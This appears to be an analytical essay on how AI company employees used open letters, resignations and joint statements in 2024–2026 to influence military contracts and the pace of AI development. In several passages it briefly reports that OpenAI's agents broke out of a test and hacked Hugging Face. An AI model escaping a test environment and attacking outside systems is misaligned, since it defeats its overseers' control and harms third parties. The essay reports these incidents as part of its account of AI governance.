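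The job market is also not weak for everybody. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer, who left again in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). People like him are in a position to threaten their employer, but there are very few of them. Most of Google's signatories in 2018 were not in that position either, but they had safe jobs and could have found others.

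The loss of the mailing lists probably reduced the number of signatures in 2026. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the agreement because Google had never clearly told them about it. But Google's workers can still organise on a large scale. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures, more than four times as many as the Pentagon letter had in May (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)). That petition had a union behind it and concerned employees' own jobs. The signature counts alone don't show whether the Pentagon letter lacked an organisation to spread it or fewer employees cared enough about its subject to take the risk.

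The Pentagon's AI budget has grown enormously, but Google's later deal was not obviously worth more than Maven, the one it gave up. A contract that the Pentagon gave Google in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, which is less than the sales team had hoped Maven would bring in each year. The Next Web reports that the 2026 defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and that the department asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone in 2027, but these sums cover all suppliers. The larger budgets may still have made Google keener on future work.

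Google faced a new pressure in 2026, because the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown it that a refusal might mean losing other government business as well. Google could also point out that other companies had already accepted the same terms, but it could have said something similar in 2018, when Amazon was also doing some Maven work and both Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services to intelligence agencies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states have good reason to use powerful technology companies for their own ends rather than restrain them, and the dispute with Anthropic was an unusually blunt example of this.

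But that pressure came too late to explain most of the reversals. By the time the Pentagon turned on Anthropic, Google had dismissed the Nimbus protesters, ignored the DeepMind letter and deleted the weapons pledge. This order suggests that management had decided by 2021 that it wanted military customers and could tolerate the objections. Greene had also wanted them in 2018, but Google had not yet learned how much a protest would hurt the company or how long it would last, as it had by 2026 after years of experience.

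**Attention.** OpenAI is a useful comparison because it faced the same government and much the same job market that spring. After it signed with the Pentagon, customers boycotted ChatGPT and employees objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that the published part of OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's contract, offered some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance.

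So the government's pressure left at least some room for concessions, and OpenAI had more reason to make them. Its deal came first, right after Anthropic's refusal, and got far more press coverage. Google signed later, when, according to the DeepMind researcher, it could hope that people had "moved on". But OpenAI also depends more on one consumer product, and its employees may have been more willing to leave, so comparing the two companies can't show how much press attention mattered.

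## What does a resignation achieve?

In 2026, Alex Turner, Sofia Liguori and others resigned from Google over its military work, but Google's agreement with the Pentagon stayed in force. Resignations over AI have rarely reversed the decision that provoked them, but they do deprive the employer of someone's labour. They also send outsiders a signal, which is more credible if whoever resigned gave up a lot to leave. And resigning may free a person to say things that an employee can't.

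The lost labour usually matters least. The dozen or so people who left Google over Project Maven were a tiny fraction of its engineers. OpenAI lost several prominent safety researchers in May 2024, yet jobs there were still highly sought after in June, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

A resignation is stronger evidence that a researcher thinks their company is reckless if few researchers who think it is careful would resign in the same way. To use invented figures, suppose 1 in 50 researchers who think their company is reckless would give up a large sum to leave and say so. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of those who think it is careful would do the same, because of a grudge or a wish for fame. A resignation of this kind then raises the odds that the researcher believes the company is reckless by a factor of 20. If leaving meant giving up no money, more people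 in both groups would do it, perhaps 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, and the odds would rise only fivefold.

In either case, outsiders learn what the person believes but not whether the belief is correct, and they learn little about anyone else. If all 5,000 employees of a company thought it was careful, about five would still resign in this expensive way.

### Founding a competitor

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also contributed.

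Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's research, and several of the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic had helped build GPT-3, so their departure was a serious loss of labour. It did not stop OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than two years later. But Anthropic's founders, unlike most people who resign in protest, went on doing the same kind of work under their own rules.

The argument that this made AI safer relies on other companies copying Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This relies on the same scarcity of talent that gives employees bargaining power, but the pressure comes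 from people who declined a job rather than people threatening to leave one.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the effects are usually good. But he worries that some candidates praise a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

The best evidence of copying is the spread of safety frameworks, policies that tie a company's precautions to how dangerous its models have become. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, because the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before a summit in November 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strictest part of its framework, a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold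 unless it could be sure the model would be safe. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

By then Anthropic was one of the competitors moving ahead quickly. Amodei admits that his strategy works better when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy both Anthropic's safety practices and its pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped push OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Anthropic had built a chatbot by the summer of 2022 and was holding it back, so it may have sped up a competitor even while being cautious.

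It is hard to know what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. The company would have had their help, and it would still have faced competition from Google, Meta and Chinese companies. The evidence so far that Anthropic intensified the race looks somewhat stronger than the evidence that it restrained anyone. Its rivals copied a type of document, but the promise that could have stopped a model did not last under competition. Some former supporters now take a much harsher view of Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

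### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build artificial general intelligence responsibly. Departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

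In May two more prominent people, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team. Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar research.

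Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May, the day Leike published his criticism. Altman said the next day that the provision had genuinely embarrassed him. OpenAI later told Engadget that it had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released all former employees from their agreements (*AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*).

OpenAI's release of former employees from their exit agreement is the clearest concession that any resignation from an AI company has produced. According to Vox, the agreement forbade people who had signed it even to acknowledge that it existed, which helps explain how its terms had stayed secret. Kokotajlo said publicly that he had refused to sign, which left him free to describe the terms. Vox then published them, and the releases began within a week.

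Altman gave a partly different explanation, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and had already spent about a month rewriting its exit papers. If that is right, the rewriting began around the time Kokotajlo left, and his refusal may have prompted it. A rewrite would also have helped only people who left later. OpenAI did not release those who had already signed until after the Vox report.

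The change delayed no product, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing except protection from criticism. Keeping the terms would have worried nearly every employee, because even those with no concerns about AI safety had equity to lose. So did anyone considering a job offer. Few other safety disputes have given the rest of the staff such a direct financial reason to side with the critics.

The concession should also be hard to reverse. OpenAI could impose new restrictions on people who leave in the future, but it can't bind those it has already released unless they sign a new agreement.

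On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. As Engadget summarised the letter, it asked AI companies to:

- avoid non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements that stop employees from raising concerns about risk
- support an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators
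- allow a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against employees who voice safety concerns

The letter can't have caused OpenAI to drop the exit terms, because OpenAI had already announced the change in May. The signatures show that people speak more openly after they leave. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names.

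OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included members of its board. Both were internal, but the letter's signatories wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. Google and Anthropic did not answer Engadget's questions. Whistleblower laws later addressed some of the letter's demands, but the companies conceded little in direct response.

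Platformer complained that the letter contained surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. In an interview published the same day, Kokotajlo's only specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the allegations lacked detail. A former employee released from a non-disparagement agreement can call the company reckless, but a separate duty of confidentiality may still prevent them from publishing the emails that would prove it.

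### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to TechSpot, he added that no other human activity was as dangerous.

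Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed they had to get there first, because nobody else would act responsibly. This is close to the reasoning that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Coxon suggesting that a solution might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

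Coxon told Mills (2026), for *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Mills contrasts this with researchers at other companies who resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, but it would probably lose value if governments took his advice, so it hardly gave him a selfish reason to warn people. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought that giving up his Anthropic equity protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions when the company went public.

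The warning spread much further than earlier ones. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September, paddo put the first post at 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's, who left Anthropic in February. The number of readers was smaller, because one person can view a post several times.

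Forlini and a colleague thought people were more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Coxon also got support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

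Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Coxon's resignation showed outsiders what one recent recruit believed, but Hubinger's agreement was evidence about the company, because he ran the team responsible for the problem and had an obvious reason to play it down a few weeks before the flotation. Some readers instead took his post as marketing, reasoning that a technology that could kill everyone must be powerful.

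The resignation revealed very little about what either company had done. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. Forlini objected that he offered no documents, no examples and no proposal that the public or regulators could easily act on. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company. Forlini is right about the evidence but overstates the problem with the proposal. A temporary ban on improving capabilities is a clear enough idea, although Coxon did not say who would impose it or when it would end.

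### What Anthropic changed

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with access much like an employee's who would check whether the company kept its safety promises. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

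Coxon's resignation may not be why Amodei changed his mind, although the timing suggests it. Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also started to act before Coxon left. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that the company had built a system to stop models from escaping their tests and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

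According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's essay appeared hours after Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down. Both companies may have been responding to the summer's events, or to Coxon, who had criticised them together.

The resignation most likely affected when Amodei published the essay and how strongly he worded it, more than what Anthropic decided to do. A company would find it difficult to agree in four days on a 3,800-word plan that opens it to outside inspectors. A draft or an internal decision dated before 8 September would confirm this. If Anthropic's managers first discussed embedded evaluators on 9 September, Coxon would deserve much more credit.

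By December 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In the second essay, published in November, Amodei also proposed a five-part law that included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards it. These are real changes, but they fall well short of the ban Coxon had suggested, and Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI.

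The political effect is just as hard to isolate. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he was already drafting it, according to paddo.

### Leaving or staying

Hirschman's worry about exit applies to all these resignations. OpenAI lost Amodei's group by 2021 and much of its superalignment leadership in 2024. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. A few more safety-minded colleagues probably would not have prevented his return, since they would have been heavily outnumbered. But Amodei and the others had been senior staff and could have argued about the many smaller decisions that never reached the press.

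The influence people give up by leaving depends on how much they had. Leike ran a team, but it was already struggling for computing power, so he may have given up less than his title suggests. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and did not work on safety. It is hard to believe he would have had more effect as one of more than 5,000 employees than he did by speaking to an audience of millions. Hubinger would give up far more, because Anthropic's managers need his team to tell them whether a model is safe.

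People who stay may also lend their credibility to what they oppose. Daniela Amodei stressed Anthropic's "safety-first" culture in a speech a few hours before its shares began trading. A company can make that claim much more easily while respected safety researchers work there. Their research may also make the company's models easier to sell. An employee who wins a few arguments each year could therefore do more to help the company build something dangerous than to prevent it.

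Anthropic benefits from employing Hubinger, but people listened to him about Coxon largely because he still worked there. If he had resigned the month before, his post would have been one more warning from a former employee. Coxon had made the subject unavoidable by leaving. Each did something the other would have found difficult, so a researcher's best choice may depend on what colleagues do.

Company records could show which consideration matters more. They would need to show how often employees objected to a release or an experiment, how often managers changed their plans as a result, and whether either number fell after prominent critics left. The departures did harm if objections had been changing decisions and then stopped, but the critics gave up very little by leaving if managers had ignored the objections all along. If people who stay lend a company credibility, it should have more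 trouble recruiting researchers, keeping customers or persuading legislators after a respected critic resigns. If nothing changes, the critic's presence was probably not worth much to the company.

Simply comparing a company's decisions before and after a resignation would mislead, because people tend to resign when they are already losing the argument. Safety work might have declined at OpenAI in 2024 even if Leike had stayed. It would be better to study critics who left for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's job in another city. The company loses these critics without any public protest, so a later change in its decisions would be much better evidence of the influence they had inside it.

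## Can employees of rival companies hold a common line?

A company that gives in to its staff may lose the work to a competitor whose staff object less. Employees of several companies can try to prevent this by making the same demand of all their employers at once. Employees tried this twice in 2026, first over military contracts and then over the pace of AI development.

### When a joint letter can help

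Suppose a customer asks two companies to drop a limit on how it may use their models. Each company can hold to the limit or give way. The table shows how good each outcome is for one company, in invented points. The same scores apply to the other company.

| What the company does | If its rival holds | If its rival gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Holds (in either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Gives way in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
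| Gives way in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores one point more by giving way than by holding, whatever its rival does. Both therefore give way and score one point each, although they would have scored three each if both had held. In the assurance game, a company does better by holding if its rival holds, so each will hold if it is confident enough that the other will.

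Let p be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is then worth 3p on average. In the assurance game, giving way is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so a company should hold if p is more than one half. Suppose managers put p at 0.4, and a letter signed by their rival's staff persuades them to raise it to 0.7. The letter changes their better choice from giving way (1.4 against 1.2) to holding (2.1 against 1.7).

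In the prisoner's dilemma, giving way is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is one point more than holding, whatever the value of p. So even if a letter changes what managers expect, they still do better by giving way.

A letter can do more if it threatens resignations. If those resignations would take two points from a company that gives way, the company should hold in both games. The customer can make threats too. If it can take a point and a half from any company that holds, giving way becomes the better choice even in the assurance game.

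### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement.

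Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but thought current AI was too unreliable to power them.

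Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, had ordered in January that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department threatened to stop using Claude and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to force the removal of the limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He refused on 26 February.

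According to Mills, the Pentagon's position was that it would obey the law and that a private company should not dictate how it handled national security. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) reports that neither cited any legal authority. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies.

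### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Google and OpenAI were also negotiating with the Pentagon. As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of both companies signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that officials were exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, which could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". They wanted their managers to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

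By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) puts the count two days later at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. That was about 0.3% of the staff of Google's parent company and roughly 1% of OpenAI's. The total was close to 900 by 10 March.

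The letter's organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, checked that signatories worked at Google or OpenAI but let them withhold their names from the public. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half had done so when the letter had 450 signatures.

The signatories' reasoning is right if the companies are in an assurance game. But OpenAI's managers already knew where Anthropic stood, because Amodei had published his refusal, and they weren't short of information about their own staff either. On 27 February Altman told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

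The letter also left out xAI, which had reached an agreement with the Pentagon earlier that week. Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon could have used xAI's model, though it might have liked that model less.

### Did OpenAI give way?

OpenAI maintained that it had held the line. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the company's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI relied partly on technical safeguards to enforce them. The Pentagon could use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI would run its own safety filters, and its employees with security clearances would stay involved.

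This argument is serious because a written ban does little if the customer can break it in secret. A supplier that can watch for misuse may therefore be better protected than one with stricter wording. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

But the contract's wording was much weaker than the red lines. It permitted "all lawful purposes" and ruled out directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The surveillance clause covered "private information" but did not mention records the government buys, which were what worried Amodei. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply allowed all lawful use, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

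OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public. The Decoder reported that some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, which reached first place in Apple's App Store. Altman then asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to rework the contract.

On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms. The Pentagon could not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban now covered surveillance with commercially acquired data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Mills reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. Altman admitted to his staff that the company shouldn't have rushed out the first deal.

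The change on purchased data was a real concession. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered and said the new wording addressed them, though he did not think the public should have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies (TechRadar). The Pentagon can still argue about what counts as intentional, for example if it collects information about Americans while looking for something else. The additions did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, so the protesters made progress on only one of their two demands.

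Staff pressure probably contributed. Altman wrote his apology for employees before he shared it with the public. But customers were leaving at the same time, and he spent the weekend trying to answer questions on X, so he evidently cared what outsiders thought too. The letter had warned him before the deal that some of his staff would object, and he went ahead, though the letter may have made him quicker to repair the agreement.

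Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, counted at least one departure from OpenAI over the deal by 10 March. The letter had not committed anyone else to resign, so it showed managers what their staff wanted but added little to the consequences of ignoring them.

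Google signed a classified agreement of its own in April, so neither company did what the signatories had asked. The staff had agreed with one another, but their chief executives did not. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of lying in public. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

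### The employees' brief and the courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the whole industry.

The employees who signed the amicus brief all did so in a personal capacity. In the blog post *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026), a Google researcher, accepted that the government could drop a contract whose limits it disliked, but thought the designation was retribution. He expected the risk to his career to be small, and decided there was no point in building a reputation if he never used it for something he believed in.

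The brief called for much less from the signatories' employers than the letter had. Managers who wanted military contracts could still object to the government blacklisting AI companies, since their own company might be next. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name, and OpenAI had already opposed the designation.

Anthropic has since won one case and lost another, because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under the narrower law. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to tell its contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

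On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards. It also said that when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, officials wondered whether the company might cut them off. Anthropic said the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that under the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk without bad motives.

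The judges agreed that Anthropic's public campaigning on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for what it had said. If this finding holds, an AI company can safely criticise military policy but takes a large risk if it acts on that criticism.

Judge Henderson warned in dissent that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and becoming a designated threat. In the payoff table, the ruling lets the customer take points from any company that holds. Managers who privately share their employees' view would then have a stronger reason to give way.

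On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

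A victory might come too late to restore the work. In September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone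 to slow down yet.

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 the next day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the first day's list, which has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

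More than three-quarters of these people gave their names, compared with about half in February. Doing so was much safer this time. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. At OpenAI, more than three times as many people signed as had signed the February letter by the end of that month. The two letters concerned different subjects, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of management's approval, but an employee deciding whether to sign would have noticed that the company's chief scientist already had.

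Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the help to OpenAI's researchers. The difference matters because researchers who drafted a demand and won their employer's support for it would have changed the company's position, whereas a company that helped write its employees' petition may have used them to lobby for something it already wanted.

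### Is it still peer pressure?

For most of its signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* resembled joint lobbying. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and supporting a request to someone other than Anthropic. She risked little, and Anthropic did not have to give up a product or a contract.

The wording made it easy for people with very different views to sign. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei, who opposes a pause, signed too. Mowshowitz thinks this was skilful drafting. The organisers asked for preparation rather than a slowdown and did not spell out the danger of extinction, which got them far more senior signatories than a blunter text would have.

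Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement understated the danger. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about how likely a bridge is to collapse and begin by praising the commutes the bridge could make possible. He argued that authorities would close such a bridge at once. His criticism describes the text fairly, but a statement he approved of would probably have attracted fewer executives, whose involvement is why so many newspapers and officials paid attention.

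John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement partly because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. If a signatory's employer later opposes a plan for pacing AI, critics can point out that the company's own leaders asked for one, which could become a form of peer pressure even if the signing was not.

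Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. If the statement had included that request, the signatories would have been asking their own employers to act, and the executives' signatures would have been much stronger evidence of what they were prepared to do.

### Changing the game

Axios describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone could lose its customers, its lead and its best staff. If that description is right, a letter can't solve the problem by informing the companies about one another. The signatories' request to the government makes sense because a regulator can remove the temptation to break an agreed limit if it can detect violations and fine a company more than it gained.

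The harder part is detecting whether a company has broken the common line. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind them all to the same rules. Without verification, each company would have to trust what its rivals say about training runs it can't see.

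Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous people think the technology is. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If he is right, a company that races ahead while everyone else slows down dies with the others instead of winning four points. It would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did, which makes this an assurance game, and better information about its rivals could be enough for coordination. A manager who thinks the danger is small sees a prisoner's dilemma instead. Research that settled how dangerous automated AI development is could therefore help coordination as much as another thousand signatures.

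### What the US government has done

The government has shown little public sign of starting to build the tools the signatories asked for. Altman had discussed them with the White House, according to Axios, and wanted the government rather than any company to decide when to use them.

The Trump administration was already controlling some releases before the statement came out. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. The government can use these powers to hold back an American company's product, but not to verify that a competitor in China, or even in California, has slowed its research.

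In September the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss pacing frontier AI development at a planned meeting on AI, which suggests that the topic was not yet firmly on the agenda (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown that month, major developers supported him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

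### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The suit's legal theory is ordinary in other industries. If four carmakers agreed to delay their better cars, buyers would get less for their money, and a court would not excuse them just because they believed slower progress was good for society. But the subscribers will generally need to show that the companies agreed with each other. Competitors who reach the same opinion separately, and say so, have not broken the law. American law also usually allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition,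 and this is what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were doing.

Antitrust law leaves employees more freedom than their companies. Engineers at Google and OpenAI who sign the same letter don't set their companies' prices or release dates. Chief executives do, so the executives who gave *Pacing the Frontier* its influence could also make it more useful as evidence of a conspiracy. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, named antitrust as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

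"We Will Not Be Divided" asked managers at OpenAI and Google, two competing suppliers, to refuse the Pentagon's terms together. If OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai had agreed to do that, the Pentagon might have accused them of an illegal boycott, though each was free to refuse separately. A public letter from staff is a fairly safe way to avoid this problem, because managers can learn from it what employees at both companies will tolerate and then decide without speaking to each other.

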